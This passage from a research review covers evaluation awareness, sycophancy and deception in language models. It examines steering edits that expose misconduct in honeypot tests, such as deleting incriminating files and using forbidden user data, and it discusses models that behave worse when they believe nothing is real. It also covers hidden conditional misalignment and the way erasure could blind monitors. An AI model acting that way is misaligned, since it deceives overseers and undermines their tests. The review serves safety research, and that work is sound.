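Steering along ten random features at the same size caused no misconduct in the honeypots, which is good evidence that the feature edits did not cause misconduct by damaging the model generally. This control is weaker evidence for the directions made from contrasting descriptions, because Anthropic did not standardize their size. The 9% figure also comes from the most effective of many directions, and the increase in research sabotage was one or a few trials out of 50, which could be chance.

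One of the contrasting descriptions caused the model to delete the incriminating files in the honeypot described above. The model had originally refused without mentioning a test, so an unspoken belief that it was being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the edited model deleted the files without discussing whether to do so, which was unusual even among responses that involved misconduct. Anthropic considered whether the edit had "degraded its reasoning capabilities somewhat". The researchers had excluded garbled responses, but that would not catch a model that reasoned less well while still writing fluently.

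There is less evidence on whether the edited model still recognises harm. Anthropic argued that its directions were unlikely to include ethics, because the contrasting descriptions did not mention good or bad behaviour and the features did not seem to encode it. This argument from labels is reasonable, but asking the edited model which actions were harmful would have been a more direct test. In one transcript, when the researchers suppressed the "Fake or suspicious content" feature, the model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" while writing that this violated the company's policy, so at least in this case it still recognised the rule it was breaking.

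That feature also shows why the two routes are hard to separate. Suppressing it made the model more likely to comply with harmful instructions in simulated conversations, but a model also needs to recognise fake and suspicious content in real use. Without a realistic version of each scenario, we can't tell how much of the increased compliance is the model's ordinary behaviour and how much the edit caused.

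Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier version of the model, where the same edits caused more misconduct than in the final version. Some edits raised the rate above the roughly 11% that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, showed in the honeypots without any edits. The final version never exceeded that rate, and Anthropic concluded that later training had improved the model's conduct in ways that did not depend on evaluation awareness. This is plausible, but the edits also worked less completely on the final version. In the earlier version, nearly all of them eliminated any mention of a test. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have occurred because the model's belief that it was being tested had become harder to suppress.

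The researchers also checked whether the features' activity predicted misconduct without any edit. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version, it did so better than chance, even among responses that never mentioned a test, but it explained little of the variation.

### When awareness makes conduct worse

Models have since become more aware of being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

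Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an attempt to read unspoken beliefs. A second network translated Claude's internal vectors into sentences, and another model looked for places where these sentences differed from what Claude had written. Claude behaved well throughout a long simulated conversation with a lonely user, but the translations described the exchange as a graded exercise even though nobody had mentioned grading.

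In other transcripts, the translations suggested that the model considered the environment fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Most of these transcripts came from an early version, and Anthropic had selected them because they looked concerning, so they don't show how common this is. But they do show that the belief can make a model behave worse, whereas testers usually worry that it makes a model behave better. A model that thinks nothing is real may be less careful, and suppressing the belief could then improve its conduct.

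Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found something similar in smaller models. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers and gave it 200 harmful requests. Steering towards "ordinary use" made the model safer and steering towards "test" made it less safe, shifting the share of successful attacks by 7.5 percentage points. Random directions of matched size had no such effect.

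Averaged over 35 models, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% with the original prompt to 12.2% when the prompt called the situation real, and to 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model. These results make more sense if "this is a test" combines two beliefs, that someone is watching and that nothing real is at stake. The first seems to make models more careful and the second less careful. Removing a single direction for "test" may suppress both beliefs at once, and the overall effect would depend on which was stronger in that scenario.

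### What models encode, say and do

Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across 37 models. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that were better at classifying transcripts as tests were less affected by how a harmful request was framed (rank correlation −0.79). But how well a model classified transcripts did not predict how clearly a probe could distinguish tests from non-tests using the model's vectors.

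Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap between what models encode and what they write. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, a probe using the 16 contrasting prompt pairs from Hua and co-authors separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt also predicted whether the model would mention a test little better than a random direction did.

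Steering towards "test" nevertheless made several models mention tests more often. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B and by 0.2 for the larger Olmo3-32B. Steering away from "test" did not consistently reduce the score, which was already close to zero. At some strengths, steering damaged Qwen3-32B enough that it returned empty responses.

A tester cannot conclude that an edit has suppressed a model's awareness of being tested just because the model stops mentioning tests. The edit may have changed only what the model says, and even a model that never mentioned tests may have been responding to them. Testers have to measure behavior separately, as Anthropic did.

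### Is format part of the belief?

Most benchmarks have a recognisable format, such as four options labelled A to D. Devbunova tested whether probes detect anything besides format by varying format and purpose independently. She had a language model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as conversational tests. The table shows the percentage of prompts that two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests. She trained the standard probe only on actual benchmark questions and ordinary chat, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt.

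| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational tests | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned the format. The paired probe looks much better, but Devbunova tested it on more prompts from the same four sources. It might have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark and the rewriting model's style, which have little to do with whether a model believes it is being tested.

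Whether format is a proxy depends on what Z stands for. If Z is the fact that a prompt belongs to a test, format is an effect of Z, because test writers choose it, and it can serve as a proxy. If Z is the model's belief that it is being tested, format is one of the causes of Z. Format isn't a constituent of Z in either case, since a student can paste a multiple-choice question into a real conversation and a tester can write a casual message.

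A small model's belief that it is being tested, however, may be little more than recognition of the format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial details such as made-up names. In models with about 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60%, while remembered benchmarks and reasoning about the tester's purpose made up about 35%. Stated reasons can be unreliable, but another measurement supported the same conclusion. The most influential 5% of words and word fragments accounted for about 70% of the signal in a small model and 45% in a larger one.

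On 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests, steering changed the models' answer in 27% of cases, rewriting the prompt in 48%, and doing both in about 70%. These figures cover only what the models said about the prompts, so they don't show any change in behaviour. Rewriting also changes the cues that models use both to recognise a test and to judge danger. Removing answer options is unlikely to affect the judgement of danger, but making a suspicious scenario look ordinary might.

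A direction that mainly encodes format, such as the presence of answer options, is of little use for honeypots, which often contain emails and files instead. Suppressing it would not remove the model's suspicion that the scene is staged. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the model's good conduct did not depend on recognising the test.

### How wording changes the direction

Even with the format held fixed, the fitted direction depends heavily on how the contrasting prompts are worded. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, paired six wordings that announce a test with six that suggest ordinary use, in every combination and around identical tasks, which gave 36 directions for each model. Directions fitted with the same wording on different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions fitted with different wordings had an average cosine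 of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all wordings. If the rest of each direction is independent of the others, a direction fitted with one wording has a cosine of √0.27, or about 0.52, with the common part. Averaging directions from 20 independently chosen wordings would raise this to about 0.94. The common part might still include something besides the model's belief that it is being tested, such as a formal tone or a sense of being watched, so the control for recognition of harm is still needed after averaging.

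Noël's results also cast doubt on comparisons between models. When he scored four models of different sizes, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Changing only the wording for ordinary use could make awareness appear to rise with size (a correlation of 0.94) or fall (−0.82).

Nayan and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence that a model's belief that it is being tested is separate from surface form. They reworded prompts so that models could no longer classify them correctly, and a probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98. But the prompts came from the same collection that Noël used for scoring. He found that surface features alone could largely separate the collection's two classes, and that directions with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of published scores. The rewording may have left some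 of those surface differences in place.

### Using suppression in safety tests

The best argument for suppressing test awareness is that fully realistic tests are difficult to build, and more capable models will probably notice smaller flaws in them. A tester can edit the model's representations while running any existing honeypot, and may discover that its behavior depends on recognizing the test even when its output doesn't show this. Even an imperfect edit can serve as a stress test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor in the honeypots under every edit Anthropic tried, which was somewhat reassuring.

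The case against relying on this method is that a tester can get almost any answer by choosing the edit's direction and strength. Anthropic tuned the strength to produce the largest visible effects without seriously degrading the model. That makes sense when looking for problems, but the resulting rate of misconduct is a poor estimate of the rate in real use. A developer who wanted a clean result could choose a weaker edit. An absence of misconduct in the financial-crime scenarios is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the model behaves well whether or not it is being tested, or that the edit did not affect the belief that mattered.

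A low rate of misconduct after suppression is therefore not, by itself, a sound basis for releasing a model.

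## Removing sycophancy and deception without removing what they share with good conduct

Suppressing evaluation awareness can expose misconduct but doesn't stop it, so developers would also like to remove misconduct directly. Two common targets are deception and sycophancy, the tendency to side with users without good reason. Both draw on abilities that a good assistant needs. It must be able to give way to users who correct it, and to represent false beliefs so that it can notice when a user has one.

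### Two reasons to change an answer

Suppose a model answers a question and the user disagrees. The user's view can influence the model's next answer by two routes:

user's view → evidence about the right answer → new answer

user's view → what would please the user → new answer

Bayes' rule shows how much a user's opinion should influence the model's answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model is 80% confident in its own (odds of 4 to 1). If a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions prefers the other answer, the odds fall to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the user is right 90% of the time, the odds fall to 4 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.4 to 1, and the model should switch.

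This example has 400 conversations, 100 of each kind in the table. The user always proposes an answer that differs from the model's, and either the user or the model is right. The invented numbers show how often the model adopts the user's answer.

| The user is | Changes now | Changes the evidence justifies | Changes if an eraser removes the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with no reason given | 60 | 25 | 0 |
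| Wrong, with no reason given | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Right, with a good reason | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong, with a poor reason | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Correct final answers out of 400 | 240 | 290 | 200 |

An ideal edit would remove 35, 45, 10 and 50 changes from the four rows and keep the rest. Erasing the user's view outright is worse than leaving the sycophantic model alone, because the model then no longer responds to any of the 200 valid corrections.

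A test with only mistaken users would miss this. On those 200 conversations, the model with the user's view erased gets every answer right, while the ideally edited model gets 185. *BASIL* (2025) similarly objects to measuring sycophancy by how often models change their answers, because some changes may be rational.

The ideal edit also loses 35 correct answers in the top row, which the model reached only by deferring to someone who happened to be right. This lowers accuracy but is not a fault in the edit. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, likewise judge a change of answer by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer was correct.

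### Does approval have its own route?

Shapira and colleagues doubt that approval explains much of sycophancy. They gave four leading models multiple-choice questions with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, also made little difference. On this view, sycophancy comes mostly from giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence.

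If that is right, there is a single route that is too strong, not two separate routes, and the edit should weaken it without cutting it. Plečko and Bareinboim asked a similar question about business necessity, which was how much of a permitted influence to allow.

Other results in the same paper suggest a separate route, at least in small models. A user who writes "I really want the answer to be" followed by one of the options expresses a wish but gives no evidence. Llama-3.1-8B still abandoned correct answers 58% of the time after such wishes, and Qwen2.5-7B 74%, compared with 57% and 51% after plain statements of belief or doubt. Merely mentioning an option may make a model more likely to choose it, so a useful control would mention the option without expressing a wish.

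A model that rarely adopts users' answers may just rarely change its own, even when they are wrong. Another experiment by Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had first answered wrongly, where the claim supported the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a more credible source suggested the answer, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

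### Edits that also reduce useful corrections

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the two behaviours share mechanisms by looking for weights that supported sycophantic answers but mattered little for ordinary ones. They set 1,000 of these weights to zero, out of the billions in the model. Under the standard prompts, Llama then abandoned 38% of its correct answers, down from 57%, and its general abilities barely changed.

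The edit also made the model less responsive to reliable sources. When a reliable source corrected one of the model's wrong answers, the model's shift towards the right answer, measured in log-odds, fell by 53%. Its shift towards a user's wrong answer fell by only 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where the shift towards right answers fell by 25% and the shift towards wrong ones by 42%. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 selected weights were the same as before.

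Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried training instead. They measured how often a model abandoned a right answer under bare pressure (yielding) and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note (updating). One version of Llama-3.1-8B learned only to resist pressure, and another learned to do that and to accept evidence. The table shows the changes in percentage points on four sets of questions:

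| Questions | Resist pressure: yielding | Resist pressure: updating | Both: yielding | Both: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about obscure subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only to resist pressure removed much of its ability to update its answers in fact-checking, but not on obscure facts. Training it both to resist pressure and to update was clearly better for this model, though it made the model yield more in algebra. The combined training worked less well for Qwen3-8B, which yielded less to begin with.

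Ma and colleagues also found that the directions for yielding and updating typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.6. Erasing the yielding direction would therefore remove about 36% of the updating direction's squared length. When they steered along only the part of each direction that the other doesn't share, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to only 10 out of 36.

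Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, seem to contradict this. They compared sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim, with genuine agreement, where the claim is true. The directions for the two behaviours were almost identical in early layers (cosine 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). On average, steering Qwen3-30B along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 points and no other measured behaviour by more than about 1 point.

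The results are compatible because most of these experiments used questions the model could already answer. A model that ignored the user completely would still agree with every true claim about them, so measuring genuine agreement doesn't test whether the model accepts corrections. Using ordinary accuracy as a control has the same weakness. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a few early attention heads carry the user's stated opinion, and that disabling them reduced sycophancy while leaving factual accuracy largely intact. Erasing the user's view in the example above would have the same effect.

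Other anti-sycophancy methods have the same problem. According to *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27–47% of valid corrections. The paper's own method, which trains models to reason about their uncertainty, raised this to 65–80%. *SWAY* (2026) reports that telling two Claude models not to be sycophantic made them disagree with users more. Testers should also let the model reason before it answers, since *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes depends on how much the model can write first.

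### Length and agreement in reward models

Some sycophancy probably comes from reward models, which developers train to predict which answers human raters prefer and then use to train language models. Raters tend to favour answers that agree with them. They may also favour long answers, either because these include a step that shorter ones leave out or because length itself impresses them.

When completeness makes an answer both longer and better, removing everything that predicts length also removes information about quality. An eraser that makes the average reward equal for long and short answers would push good long answers below good short ones, just as global erasure put female nurses below male nurses. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to leave things out.

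*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward model with a penalty that enforces counterfactual invariance, so that the reward doesn't depend on irrelevant features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the representation into two parts. One part predicts the raters' preferences. The other must contain as little information about those preferences as possible, but the two together must be enough to reconstruct the original representation.

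With this method, the average reward for preferred answers to mathematics problems hardly varied with length, while other reward models penalised long answers. Looking only at preferred answers was sensible because it roughly tests the conditional target, with preference as the permitted label. A language model trained with the new reward model solved 74.0% of the standard test problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model.

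The test for sycophancy was much narrower. The researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, then before equal shares of both in the test data. Accuracy was 1.7 points lower than after training on clean data, versus 11.4 points lower for an ordinary reward model. But a stock phrase is not evidence that an answer is good, so all of its influence is unacceptable. Agreement is harder to handle because an answer that agrees with the user is sometimes correct.

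The method also learns what is relevant from the raters' choices. If raters consistently reward flattery, flattery predicts their choices, and the training objective doesn't mark it as irrelevant. As with the two lending scenarios, researchers can't tell from preference data alone why raters preferred an answer. To find out, they could pad some answers without adding content and have experts check whether raters still prefer them.

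### What deception is made of

A lie usually involves a false statement, some idea of what the listener believes, and an aim to mislead. Deception requires that aim, since without it we would call the statement a mistake or a story. The other two elements also occur in honest conduct.

Modelling other people's beliefs is a cause of deception, because a model needs this ability to lie well. It isn't a constituent of deception, since a teacher uses the same ability to find out what a student has misunderstood. Removing the ability would probably prevent skilful lies, but it would also make the model worse at explaining things, noticing a user's mistaken assumptions and recognising scams.

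Fiction usually contains false statements without causing deception. A novelist who writes a lying villain, for example, deceives no one. Removing whatever fiction and lies have in common from a model's representations could damage its ability to write stories, hypothetical examples and proofs that begin with a false assumption. However, if playing a dishonest character leads a model to deceive its actual user, role-play is also a cause of deception.

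Keeping confidences, like deception, can involve withholding information, but it is normally legitimate. A hospital's assistant that declines to reveal a patient's address withholds information without misleading anyone. If it falsely claimed that the hospital had no address on file, that claim would be deceptive, but keeping the address secret would still be legitimate. Removing the tendency to withhold information would make the model unsafe to trust with passwords or medical records.

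The contrast data determine how much of this an eraser removes. Give each ingredient its own axis, and suppose an engineer compares lies with plain statements of fact, then deletes the direction between them. The last column shows how much of each example's squared distance from a plain fact disappears:

| Example | False statement | Tracks what others know or believe | Aims to mislead | Share removed |
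|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lie about a test result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A villain's lie in a novel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| A true but misleading answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Declining to reveal an address | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

This eraser affects the novel as much as the misleading answer. Comparing lies with fictional lies would isolate the aim to mislead, so an eraser built from that comparison would not affect the novel or the refusal. In a real model, the ingredients don't have separate axes, and the aim may be the hardest one to label. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between deception and sycophantic agreement is an open question.

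### Persona vectors and their side effects

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and co-authors introduced persona vectors, which apply the same kind of comparison to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how an automatic system starts from a written description of a trait and takes the difference between the model's average vectors with and without it. Developers can subtract this vector as the model writes. Another method, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that training is less likely to build the trait into the weights.

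Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves general ability. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also preserves safety. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either hallucination (making things up) or sycophancy, adding the matching vector at various strengths. Scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points. The share of harmful requests that succeeded changed much more in some cases:

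| Model | Hallucination: no steering | Hallucination: strongest steering | Sycophancy: no steering | Sycophancy: strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

The hallucination vector made the models refuse harmful requests far more often, although hallucination remained at 70% or more. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, so the vector may mainly have prevented that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which were inconsistent across benchmarks. For the largest model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on another test. Each result comes from a single run, but the experiment shows why general ability is too weak a control.

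*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven side effects in two Gemma models and found that no method of editing activations had a better overall trade-off than prompting the model for the desired behaviour.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Casademunt and co-authors proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to prevent such unwanted generalisation. The method removes chosen directions from the model's representations during training, so the model has to learn the task without them.

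*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a similar method. It identifies a small set of internal features that control emergent misalignment, then penalises the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the intended task. With prolonged training, however, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

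### Separating harmful from harmless requests

These edits work best if a harmful concept has its own direction. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a curved boundary separated harmful and harmless prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, the version published at ICML in 2026, argues that erasing harmful concepts without losing useful information is infeasible in the general nonlinear case. Feasibility depends on how the concepts are related. If harmfulness had a coordinate independent of everything else, an engineer could delete that coordinate without affecting the rest.

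Their solution is to make the boundary simpler through training:

1. A stronger model rewrites example refusals so that each one names the concepts in the request, checks whether any are unsafe, and only then refuses.
2. The researchers fine-tune the smaller model on 10,000 harmful requests with these answers and 60,000 ordinary requests.

The average success rate across six kinds of attack fell from 44.9% with ordinary refusals to 10.4%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 54.7% to 56.5%. An eraser that required no training reduced the attack success rate to 9.3%, but accuracy on the mathematics problems was 7.3%.

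The training clearly improved the model's conduct, but this is weaker evidence that it erased unsafe concepts. Plots of the representations showed a clearer separation between harmful and helpful prompts, but a two-dimensional plot can't show that one direction contains all the information about harm. The step labelled as erasing unsafe concepts is a written refusal, and the model has to recognise the harmful concept to write it. The training therefore makes the concept more explicit and removes only the willingness to help.

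### Giving a concept a known place

Another approach is to choose, before training begins, which direction in a model's representations will encode a concept. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* tests this on a small network that compresses and reconstructs colours. About 83 labelled examples, out of 96,064, pulled red towards the chosen direction during training. Deleting that direction while the network was running spoiled its reconstruction of red and partly spoiled similar colours such as orange, but left unrelated colours intact.

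Permanent removal was harder. When the researchers set the weights for that dimension to zero, this also damaged cyan, because the network had used the dimension for other colours too. They then trained another version, pushing all colours away from the reserved dimension early on and allowing red in later. Removing the dimension from this version damaged red without measurably damaging cyan.

The researchers haven't yet tried this on transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Deception would also be harder to label than red, and someone would have to decide which white lies, bluffs in games and undercover stories are to deception what orange is to red.

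### Erasing a trait or monitoring it

An edit can take effect immediately, and developers can undo it if it goes wrong. But erasing deception may also disable the tools for detecting it. If the edited vectors were linearly guarded for deception, linear monitors of those vectors would be useless, while the model might still deceive people by a nonlinear or different route. This is a realistic concern because misbehaviour returned in *BLOCK-EM*. Developers can use persona vectors either to edit a model or to monitor it, by tracking its position along the vector instead of changing it.

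People who prefer monitoring would leave the representation readable and train the behaviour. One such method is inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad trait during training so that the model doesn't adopt it in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts substantially reduced emergent misalignment when the instruction was absent. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common training fixes can hide bad behaviour until particular cues trigger it. In a small experiment it cites, the instructions that best prevented misbehaviour were also the strongest triggers for it when reused later.

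Training directly against a monitor's readings also risks teaching the model to hide the concept instead of behaving better. The researchers who anchored red reply that their method doesn't penalise a network for representing a concept and only encourages it to do so in a certain place. This seems fair for the training itself, though a later edit could still remove the information a monitor relies on.

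The case for monitoring is stronger for deception than for sycophancy. A tester can detect much sycophancy from a model's answers alone, by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion, but a good lie may look just like an honest answer. Developers who still want to erase the concept of deception could place the monitor before the eraser, so that it reads the original vector. They would also need monitors in later layers, in case the model reconstructs the concept there.
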